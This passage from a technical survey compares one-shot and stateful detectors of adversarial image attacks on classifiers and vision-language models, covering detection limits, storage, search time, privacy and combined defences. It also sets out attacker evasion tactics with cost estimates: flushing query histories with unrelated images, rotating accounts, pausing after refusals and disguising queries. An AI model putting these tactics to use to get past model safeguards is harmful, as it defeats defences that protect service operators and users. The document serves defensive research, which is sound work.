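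A lower false-positive rate reduces the upper limit on detection because it makes R smaller. Stronger noise also reduces the limit because it is less likely to fit within R. A larger ratio K_U/K_L raises the limit because the features can then shrink the differences that noise causes while keeping natural images well apart.

The theorem sets only a weak numerical limit on detection. R is never smaller than M, so the limit falls noticeably below 100% only if the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated photographs. In the attacks that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet, the average distance between consecutive queries was at least 20 times smaller than that. For noise this small, the limit is almost 100% at any false-positive rate. Reducing α_fp from 1% to 0.1% also lowers R by only 0.9%.

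Many practical detectors also violate the assumption about distances. The encoder of Chen and colleagues condenses 3,072 colour values into 256 numbers. No continuous function can do this for all possible inputs without giving some different inputs identical features. K_L would therefore have to be zero, so the theorem would set no limit. Hash-based features aren't continuous, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge.

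Their experiments are more useful to an operator. They tested the features of Blacklight and PIHA (the earlier detector whose hashes QPA uses) on a million randomly sampled pictures each from TinyImages and ImageNet. TinyImages contains the 32 × 32 pictures from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. To measure detection, they added Gaussian noise of several strengths to 100 images and varied the threshold.

At every noise strength, detecting more noisy copies meant accepting more false matches. Stronger noise made this trade-off worse for both detectors, and on ImageNet both did poorly once β exceeded 0.01. PIHA detected more than Blacklight on TinyImages. Hooda and colleagues also used 10,000 pairs of original and noisy images to estimate how unevenly each detector's features stretch distances. The stretching varied more for PIHA, which suggests a larger ratio K_U/K_L, and PIHA again had the higher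 detection rate. This fits the theorem, but two detectors are too few to confirm the relationship.

The false-positive rates in these experiments are per pair of images. An operator who wants false alarms on at most 0.1% of queries, with a million records in the history, needs a per-pair rate of about one in a billion.

An attacker can't keep increasing the noise to avoid detection without making the attack less effective. Hooda and colleagues measured how much the classifier's loss, its degree of error, rose when the attacker followed gradients estimated with different noise strengths. Stronger noise gave worse directions, and the loss rose less. Their formal result on this point can't be correct as printed, because it implies that the estimate almost always has nearly the same length as the true gradient. With 100 noise patterns and β = 0.01, the formula they use would give an estimate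 about a tenth as long. The experiment doesn't depend on that result.

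## What does each kind cost to run, and what does it cost the attacker?

A one-shot detector uses computing time on every image. A stateful detector does too, and it also has to store and search a history of queries that grows with traffic. An attacker who prepares an image offline needs only their own computer and one query. An attacker who develops the image by querying the model may need thousands of queries, new accounts, or time to wait for old records to expire.

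### Time per image for one-shot detectors

Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed several one-shot detectors on a CLIP-style model, processing one image at a time on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The times include running the image encoder, computing the features and making the detector's decision, but not data loading or one-off calibration. The last column scales the CIFAR-10 times up to a million images.

| Detector | Encoder passes | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | GPU time for a million images |
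|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 1 | 5.88 ms | 5.84 ms | 1.6 hours |
| k-NN distance | 1 | 6.01 ms | 6.15 ms | 1.7 hours |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 6.12 ms | 6.19 ms | 1.7 hours |
| Response profile, one view | 1 | 12.83 ms | 12.89 ms | 3.6 hours |
| Response profile, four views | 4 | 29.27 ms | 30.05 ms | 8.1 hours |

The confidence score takes 5.88 ms to compute. Most of that time goes to classifying the image, which the service has to do anyway. Replacing that score with k-NN distance adds 0.13 ms on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 ms on STL-10. The full response-profile detector adds about 23 ms and reduces throughput from 170 images per second to 34.

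Each extra view adds about 5.5 ms on CIFAR-10, nearly as much as a complete confidence check. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's conclusion that encoder passes take most of the time holds with four views, where the passes account for roughly 22 of the 29 ms. With one view, more than half of the 12.8 ms goes to other work, such as computing the features, so a faster encoder would help less.

NEARSIDE, PIP and MirrorCheck were not timed, but the number of passes each needs gives a rough idea of how much computation it adds. NEARSIDE's single dot product should add almost nothing. PIP's extra inference adds little if the model then writes several hundred words, but it could nearly double the computation for a one-word answer. The operator can run PIP's probe and the user's request at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

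MirrorCheck is likely to be far slower. With five encoders, it makes ten encoder passes, which would take 55 ms at 5.5 ms each. Its 50 image-generation steps would add a second if each took 20 ms.

Training a detector also takes computing time before the service opens. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's main experiments, which included 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, took about 70 hours on their GPUs. An operator would need far fewer detectors, but would have to make new adversarial images and retrain after switching to a different VLM.

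### How much a history takes to store

The storage a history needs is

number of queries × numbers per record × bytes per number.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of storing the query history of a user who continuously sends 1,800 queries per minute, the limit on Google's Cloud Vision service in 2019. Over 100 hours, that user would send 1,800 × 60 × 100 = 10.8 million queries. Each query's record has 256 numbers of 2 bytes, so the history takes 10.8 million × 512 bytes, or 5.5 GB. At $0.026 per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost $0.14 a month. Few users would send that many queries, so the average cost per user would be much lower.

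Wang and colleagues estimated the storage AdvQDet would need for a million users who send 100 queries each. AdvQDet stores 512 numbers per query at 2 bytes each, or 1,024 bytes, so the full history would take 102.4 billion bytes. They report this as 95.37 GB because they count 2³⁰ bytes (about 1.07 billion) as a gigabyte. With 4-byte numbers, the history would be twice as large.

That estimate leaves out the answers, which AdvQDet also has to store. If an ImageNet classifier returns 1,000 scores of 4 bytes each, the answer takes 4,000 bytes, almost four times as much as the image record. The answers to 100 million queries would take 400 GB. A 2,000-character VLM reply would take about 2,000 bytes, plus the space for the user's question.

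The next table compares the size of the records alone.

| Record | Bytes per query | Storage for a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' vector, 256 numbers of 2 bytes | 512 | 0.5 GB |
| AdvQDet's vector, 512 numbers of 2 bytes | 1,024 | 1.0 GB |
| Blacklight's fingerprint, 50 hashes of 32 bytes | 1,600 | 1.6 GB |
| Uncompressed 224 × 224 colour picture | 150,528 | 151 GB |

Li and colleagues report that Blacklight stores about 2 GB per million queries, which agrees with the table. They also say that one fingerprint takes 160 bytes, but this must be a slip, since 50 hashes of 32 bytes take 1,600 bytes. Blacklight's hashes therefore take up more space than either kind of vector, but the operator can search them quickly.

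### How long a search takes

Comparing whole pictures would be far too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others, using five threads on a six-core server. Vectors are much faster to compare. On an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU, Wang and colleagues compared one AdvQDet vector with a million others in 2.63 ms using 2-byte numbers and 8.29 ms using 4-byte numbers. These times don't include the CLIP encoder, which this stateful detector must also run on every image.

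An exact search compares the new vector with every stored one, so search time grows in proportion to the number of stored vectors. Wang and colleagues call the storage and search time manageable for a service with up to a million users, but their storage estimate assumes 100 queries per user, while their search test covers only one query per user. At the same speed, searching 100 million vectors would take about 0.26 seconds with 2-byte numbers. A service that received a million images a day would need three GPUs running constantly at that speed, if the vectors fit in GPU memory.

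Storage is a poor guide to the total cost of Chen and colleagues' detector. Storing the history costs only $0.14 a month, but searching its 10.8 million shorter vectors at the same speed would take about 14 ms per query. A user who sends 30 queries per second would therefore occupy a GPU for 43% of the time.

Operators can speed up the search by using an approximate method. Wang and colleagues suggest product quantization, which replaces vectors with short codes, or a graph that links similar vectors so a search visits only a few of them. But an approximate search sometimes misses the closest record, and every miss lets an attack query through.

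Blacklight uses an index of hashes to avoid searching the full history. Li and colleagues measured search times of a few milliseconds with 100,000 stored fingerprints on a desktop server, and the time hardly changed as the history grew. Chen and colleagues' detector took longer for all but the smallest histories, and its search time grew in proportion to the history. Li and colleagues believe this search time is why that detector clears its history after each alarm.

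An index is fast only if few earlier queries share each hash. An attacker might be able to slow the detector down by sending thousands of near-identical queries, because it would then have thousands of stored matches to count. The operator could prevent this by not storing a new fingerprint when a query almost exactly matches an old one.

Large pictures also produce many hashes. An ImageNet picture has 150,479 windows if each window covers 50 values and moves one position at a time. Li and colleagues suggest moving the window by up to half its length at each step, and they report little effect on detection. A step of 25 leaves about 6,020 windows.

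QPA saves time by searching only the suspicious graphs it keeps in memory, and it can analyse the graphs on disk in the background. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured average times per query of 1.86 ms on CIFAR-10, 9.87 ms on MNIST, 12.45 ms on celebrity pictures and 14.51 ms on ImageNet. QPA was 3.4 to 11.1 times as fast as Blacklight. Without its methods for managing the history, its throughput fell to about a quarter.

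Each test ran on a server with 128 processor cores and used at most 50,000 queries, so these times may not hold for a history of many millions of queries. The comparison with Blacklight may also depend on how the search was implemented. If Blacklight's search time hardly changes with the size of the history, keeping fewer records in memory should save little time.

### Keeping records of users' images

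Retaining users' queries creates privacy risks as well as storage costs. Chen and colleagues warn against keeping queries longer than necessary, and privacy is one reason they store vectors instead of pictures. But a vector still contains information about its picture. If the encoder gives similar pictures similar vectors, anyone with access to the encoder and the history can search for pictures of a particular kind.

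Blacklight's salted hashes reveal less, because nobody can recover the pixels from them. But someone who has the salt can hash a known picture and check whether a user has uploaded it. Changing the salt and deleting the old one prevents this check on old hashes, but also stops the detector from matching them with new queries. AdvQDet's stored answers may be the most sensitive records, since a VLM's reply can describe a medical scan or repeat the text of a letter.

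Some customers may want a zero-retention contract, under which the provider keeps nothing from a request after answering it. What a stateful detector can do then depends on how the contract defines the data:

- If the ban covers everything derived from a request, including hashes, the history is always empty and the detector can never raise an alarm.
- If the ban covers only pictures and text, the provider may be able to keep salted hashes for a limited time. It could not use AdvQDet's method of returning stored answers.
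- If the provider may keep records until a session ends, the detector can recognise an attack within one session, but an attacker can start a new session before the first alarm.

A company that builds an application on someone else's VLM can also run a stateful detector on its own server, under its own agreement with its users, and check each picture before passing it to the VLM. The detector's history would cover only that company's users, so it would miss an attack spread across several companies' applications.

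A one-shot detector can work under any of these contracts because it needs no record of earlier queries. But the operator could not keep flagged pictures to investigate false alarms or adjust the threshold.

### The price of avoiding an alarm

In 2019, Chen and colleagues estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make one adversarial image without ever raising an alarm. They used their most effective attack, NES with a learned disguise, which needed 13,400 queries on average and set off 97 alarms. Google's Cloud Vision service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so without a detector the attack would cost

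13,400 × $1.50 / 1,000 ≈ $20.

Suppose the detector stores the last 10,000 queries from each account. Just before an alarm, the attacker can send 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the old queries out of the history. Doing this 97 times costs

97 × 10,000 × $1.50 / 1,000 = $1,455,

which Chen and colleagues round to $1,500. A history of this size takes about 5 MB, so the operator can make the attack much more expensive for a fraction of a cent per month.

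If the detector instead keeps every query for 100 hours, sending unrelated pictures doesn't help the attacker. They have to wait 100 hours each time, or 9,700 hours (404 days) in total. The table shows this delay for different retention periods, along with the storage needed for a user who constantly sends 1,800 queries per minute.

| Retention period | Storage for the busiest user | Delay for an attacker with one account |
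|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.06 GB | 4 days |
| 24 hours | 1.3 GB | 97 days |
| 100 hours | 5.5 GB | 404 days |
| 30 days | 40 GB | 8 years |

If the operator limits the number of records in the history, the attacker must pay to send the 970,000 unrelated pictures, but could send them in nine hours at 1,800 queries per minute. With a limit on the records' age instead, the attack takes over a year but costs only the original $20. An operator could make the attacker both pay and wait by deleting a record only when it is more than 100 hours old and at least 10,000 newer queries have arrived.

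### What the estimate assumes

Chen and colleagues' estimate gives the attacker one unrealistic advantage, because they assume that the attacker knows in advance which queries would raise an alarm, although the operator keeps the encoder secret. Without that knowledge, even the unrelated pictures could raise false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per query, 970,000 of them would raise about 970 alarms, ten times as many as the attack itself.

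The attack also succeeded in only 76% of attempts. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost of a working image rises from $1,455 to about $1,900.

The most important assumption is that the attacker has only one account. Chen and colleagues expect extra accounts to cost something but don't estimate how much. Pushing old queries out of the history costs $15 each time, so an attacker who can open a new account for less would save money by letting the operator cancel the old one. At $1 each, 97 accounts plus the attack's own queries would cost $117. Storing more queries per account would not raise that total.

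Extra accounts also shorten the wait when the operator keeps records for a fixed time. An attacker who rotates among ten accounts, each with its own history, would need about 40 days instead of 404.

The estimate also depends on how many queries the attack needs. Wang and colleagues found that SurFree, a later label-only attack, fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier after 77 queries on average. Chen and colleagues' detector can raise at most one alarm in that many queries, so avoiding it would take about $15 or a single wait of 100 hours. SurFree accepted any wrong label, while the attack in the 2019 estimate had to produce a particular one. Still, the $1,500 estimate is too high for an attacker who only needs the classifier to be wrong.

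### Costs that a shared history imposes

Extra accounts don't shorten the wait when all users share one history, but the attack can still cost very little. When Li and colleagues had the attacker pause after every refusal by Blacklight, HSJA needed only 1,125 queries on average. These would cost $1.69 at the 2019 price, although the attack would take about three years. The ten short runs that Ali and colleagues used against AdvQDet would cost at most $10.50, so the operator's history mainly delays the attacker.

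The 333-day estimate for QPA comes from averages over attacks that differ widely. Li, Zhang and colleagues divided 6,721, the average number of queries an attack needs against an undefended model, by 20.2, the average number before QPA first detects the attack. More than half of the queries in the first average come from MNIST, because attacks on its handwritten digits took unusually long. On CIFAR-10, SurFree needed 167 queries without a defence and QPA first detected it after 45.2, so the same calculation gives about four days.

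### Other ways to pay

An attacker can try to use fewer accounts by disguising the queries more heavily, but this may have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues disguised NES queries with random changes in brightness. Larger changes made the gradient estimates less accurate, which raised the average number of queries from 13,500 to 24,500 and the number of alarms from 264 to 481. The success rate also fell from 55% to 43%.

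An attacker who tries to avoid detection by Blacklight can use up the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew every setting except the salt and changed just enough pixels in each query to avoid matching earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the accumulated changes exceeded the budget after 23 queries if the attacker allowed no shared hashes, and after 533 if the attacker allowed as many as the threshold permits. The two attacks they tried typically need more queries than that, 760 for ECO and 957 for HSJA.

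Learning how a secret encoder works could be a better investment for an attacker, who could use that knowledge on many images. Chen and colleagues calculate that the best strategy against their encoder would reveal about 5.6 bits of information per cancelled account, using about 68 queries. Those queries cost only 10 cents, but the researchers expect the attacker to need thousands of accounts.

A one-shot detector doesn't impose these costs on an attacker who has copies of both the model and the detector, because they can test as many images as they like offline and send only the one that works.

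Random variation in a generative VLM's answers could make a query attack more expensive even without a detector. An attacker who had to repeat each of 13,400 queries 100 times to average out the variation would need 1.34 million queries, which would cost about $2,000 at the 2019 price.

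## Does combining the two kinds help?

Each kind of detector can catch attacks that the other misses, so running both should catch more attacks than running either alone. The benefit depends on how the operator combines the two verdicts and whether the detectors make mistakes on the same inputs.

### Raising an alarm on either verdict or only on both

Let D₁ and F₁ be the one-shot detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, and D₂ and F₂ the stateful detector's. If the two verdicts on an input are independent, the combined rates are:

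| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either detector flags the input | 1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂) | 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) |
| Alarm only if both flag it | D₁D₂ | F₁F₂ |

Suppose the one-shot detector flags 80% of adversarial images made offline, 10% of the near-copies sent during a query attack, and 1% of clean images. Suppose also that the stateful detector flags 90% of the near-copies and 0.1% of everything else.

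| Input | One-shot | Stateful | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image made offline | 80% | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Near-copy in a query attack | 10% | 90% | 91% | 9% |
| Clean image | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.001% |

Raising an alarm when either detector flags an image gives about 11,000 false alarms per million clean images, while requiring both to flag it gives 10. But requiring both misses almost every adversarial image made offline.

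An operator could use each rule for a different response, refusing a query if either detector flags it and canceling the account only if both do. An attack with 1,000 near-copies would still produce about 90 joint alarms, so the attacker would probably lose the account early on.

### When the detectors make the same mistakes

The formulas can be badly wrong for a mixture of inputs, even if the verdicts are independent within each type. Suppose half the adversarial inputs in the example are images made offline and half are near-copies. Each detector then catches about 45% overall, so the formulas predict that 70% of the inputs will be caught by at least one detector and 20% by both. The true figures are 85.5% and 4.5%, because each detector catches most of what the other misses.

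Dependence between detectors can hurt the operator when the same kind of harmless input triggers false alarms in both. Park and colleagues tested GWAD and Blacklight on harmless images. Neither raised a false alarm on shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures, but on very similar pictures of heads from successive film frames, GWAD's false-positive rate was 18.0% and Blacklight's was 25.5%.

If such frames make up 1% of a service's traffic and cause all its false alarms, the two detectors' overall false-alarm rates are 0.18% and 0.25%. If we multiplied these rates, we would expect both detectors to flag the same image for less than 0.0005% of clean images. But even if their verdicts on the frames are independent, both will flag the same 4.6% of the frames, which is 0.046% of all traffic and about 100 times the estimate.

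GWAD and Blacklight are both stateful, so they have more in common than a one-shot detector and a stateful one would. But a hospital's X-rays could trigger both kinds of detector, because they differ from everyday photographs and resemble one another.

An attacker who knows about the detectors also makes their verdicts dependent by choosing inputs to evade them. The attacker has to evade both detectors if either can raise an alarm, but only one if an alarm requires both.

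### Using a cheap test to select inputs for an expensive one

In a cascade, a cheap test examines every input and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive test. If an alarm requires both tests to flag the input, the detection and false-positive rates are the same as for the second rule above. The average cost is

c₁ + r × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two tests and r is the share of inputs that reach the second. The first test needs a low threshold, because the second never examines the attacks it misses.

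*VALD* (2026) describes a cascade for generative VLMs in which both tests are one-shot. The first checks whether the image stays consistent under alterations such as cropping, blurring and JPEG compression. If it doesn't, the VLM describes the original and altered versions, and the second test compares the descriptions in a text-embedding space. If the descriptions are also inconsistent, a larger language model combines them into one answer.

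Captioning an image with LLaVA took 1.8 seconds without a defence. With the combined defence, it took 1.9 seconds if the image passed the first test and 22.9 seconds if it went through every stage. About 95% of clean images passed the first test and needed no further checks, so the average for clean images was about 1.9 + 0.05 × 21 ≈ 3 seconds. SmoothVLM, a defence that processes every image in full, took 52.7 seconds. However, an attacker could keep a GPU busy for a day by sending fewer than 4,000 images that fail both tests.

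VALD caught 91.2% to 99.9% of adversarial images, depending on the attack and which of three VLMs it protected. It also flagged 4% to 7% of clean images. The second test corrected few of the first test's false alarms, clearing at most another 1% of clean images. A second test that normally flagged 10% of clean images, with errors independent of the first test's, would have cleared 90% of those false alarms. Both tests depend on how an image responds to alterations, so a clean image that fails one may well fail the other.

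A false alarm from VALD mainly causes delay, because the user still gets an answer. On clean images, the average similarity between LLaVA's captions and the correct ones was 0.722 without VALD and 0.723 with it. Under one attack, VALD raised the similarity from 0.268 to 0.716.

The choice of alterations also matters. When VALD used only cropping, it gave no protection against M-Attack, which is designed to withstand cropping. Caption similarity was 0.359, against 0.360 with no defense. The full mixture of alterations raised it to 0.673. Blurring alone did better, at 0.707, but an operator can't know in advance which single alteration will work best.

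A cascade of a one-shot and a stateful detector would have a more basic problem. If the stateful detector came first, images made offline would never reach the one-shot detector. If the one-shot detector came first, most of a query attack's near-copies would not reach the stateful detector.

### Adding up one-shot scores over an account's history

An operator can also make a one-shot detector stateful by keeping a running total of its scores for each account. Several mildly suspicious images from one account might then justify an alarm, even if no single image would. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, provides a rule for adding up the evidence.

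In the simplest version, the detector either flags an image or passes it. After each verdict, the operator adds

λ = ln [P(verdict | attacker) / P(verdict | ordinary user)]

to the account's total. The operator raises an alarm if the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], and clears the account if it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. Here α is the intended probability of a false alarm and β the intended probability of missing an attacker.

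Suppose the detector flags 20% of an attacker's images and 1% of an ordinary user's. A flagged image adds ln(0.20/0.01) ≈ 3.00 to the total, and an image that passes adds ln(0.80/0.99) ≈ −0.21. With α = 0.1% and β = 10%, the alarm level is 6.80 and the clearing level is −2.30. Three flagged images trigger an alarm if at most ten others have passed, and 11 passes in a row clear a new account. By Wald's approximation, a decision takes about 14 images on average for an attacker and 13 for an ordinary user.

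This requires only one stored number per account, and no pictures or embeddings. But it can't help against an attacker who sends one image, and it has several other weaknesses:

- The operator has to start a new test after clearing an account, since an attack could begin later. A user who sends 1,000 harmless images goes through about 79 tests and has a 7.6% chance of a false alarm.
- An attacker can lower the total by sending harmless images. In this example, the total tends to fall if less than about 30% of the account's images belong to the attack.
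- The test assumes that verdicts are independent. If the detector wrongly flags a holiday photograph and the user uploads it three times, the total reaches 9 and raises an alarm. The operator could count similar images only once, but would then need a record of earlier images.

There may be no published test yet that combines a one-shot VLM detector with a history of image queries. The nearest result for a generative model is Nayan and colleagues' text-only test of AdvGuard, in which adding a query history improved on the one-shot stage alone. For images, the available evidence comes from classifiers and from stateful detectors paired with other defences.

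### Stateful detectors paired with other defences

Chen and colleagues combined their stateful detector, which targets query attacks, with a CIFAR-10 classifier hardened against transfer attacks. They hardened the classifier with ensemble adversarial training, which trains it on adversarial images made with several other models. To test it, they made adversarial images on a separate surrogate model, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. One of the attacks they used was FGSM, which changes the image in a single gradient step.

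| Measure | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| FGSM transfer success | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| CW transfer success, any wrong class | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| CW transfer success, chosen wrong class | 18.8% | 1.0% |

Hardening the classifier gives substantial protection against transfer attacks but nearly doubles its error on clean images. In a million clean images, the hardened classifier would make 68,000 more mistakes, while a stateful detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise 1,000 false alarms.

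Hardening the classifier reduced the Boundary attack's success rate only from 100% to 95%, though the attack set off 391 alarms on average instead of 288. The success rate of the best version of NES fell much further, from 76% to 17%. These tests treated transfer and query attacks largely separately, but an attacker can combine them by preparing an image on a surrogate model and finishing it with queries.

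Combining two signals also helps in GWAD+. In tests by Park and colleagues, GWAD alone was unaffected by up to 1.5 harmless pictures per attack query, while GWAD+, which adds the screener, could handle ten. But both parts rely on a history of queries, so GWAD+ would still miss an adversarial image made offline.

Ali and colleagues added random cropping to AdvQDet and repeated their detector-aware attack on 200 ImageNet images. Random cropping alters each input unpredictably and needs no history. The success rates in the table include the gains from repeated restarts.

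| L∞ budget | Restarts | Attack success, AdvQDet alone | Attack success, with cropping | Queries flagged, alone | Queries flagged, with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 39.0% | 21.5% | 54.7% | 69.0% |
| 0.07 | 15 | 54.0% | 35.0% | 53.8% | 68.0% |
| 0.09 | 21 | 75.5% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Cropping reduced the attack's success by 17.5 to 26.5 percentage points and also made AdvQDet flag more queries. The two defences therefore reinforced each other, so multiplying their separate success rates would not have predicted the result. But the attack still worked on almost half the images at the largest budget. A stronger version, with up to 5,000 queries per run instead of 700, raised success in a single run at the smallest budget from 11% to 17%. The comparison doesn't show how much cropping lowers accuracy on clean images.

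Tests on malware classifiers suggest that the choice of stateful detector matters more than simply having one. *MalProtect* (2023) tested several stateful defences with different malware classifiers. A query attack evaded most combinations that used earlier stateful defences at least 60% of the time, but evaded those that used MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. Malware has different features from images, so these rates don't carry over to VLMs.

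### Disrupting query attacks without a history

An operator may be able to stop query attacks without detecting them. Bokobza and Mirsky (2024), in *Counter-Samples*, propose changing every image before the classifier answers, so that the attacker gets misleading information about the slope. The defence adds a little random noise, finds the class ŷ that the classifier now predicts, and repeatedly updates the image x by

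x ← x − a∇L(f(x), ŷ),

where a is the step size and L is the classifier's loss for the predicted class. Each step makes the image look more typical of that class. An ordinary user will usually get the same label as before, while an attacker gets the answer for an image some distance from the one they sent. The defender can compute exact gradients, whereas the attacker has to estimate them from queries.

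The journal version, *Counter-Samples* (2025), reports results for ten query attacks. On ImageNet, the defence raised the average attack failure rate from 13% to 74.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the failure rate rose from 3.5% to 67.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

Much of this protection comes from the noise. In the 2024 results on ImageNet, Gaussian noise alone made the attacks fail 55% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the full defence. Compared with noise alone, the full defence raised the failure rate from 44% to 72% for the seven attacks that use scores, but only from 80% to 82% for the three that need only labels. The gradient steps might therefore add little on a generative VLM that returns only text.

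The defence also adds computation to every query. Bokobza and Mirsky used ten gradient steps by default, but a single step still gave an average failure rate of 71% on ImageNet. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, which would take a lot of computation on a large VLM. The operator would also have to choose something to use in place of the predicted class. The model's own reply might work, but the model would have to generate it first.

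Bokobza and Mirsky argue that stateful defences scale poorly and assume an attacker uses a single account. The single-account objection applies to Chen and colleagues' detector but not to detectors that share a query history across accounts, such as Blacklight. A query history could also help with a weakness of random noise. An attacker has to send repeated queries to average out the noise, and a stateful detector would easily match them.

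Counter-samples offer little protection against an adversarial image made offline. If the classifier still gives the wrong label after the defence adds noise, the gradient steps make the image look even more like the wrong class. An operator who can't keep a history could pair counter-samples with a one-shot detector, which would have to examine the image before the defence changes it.
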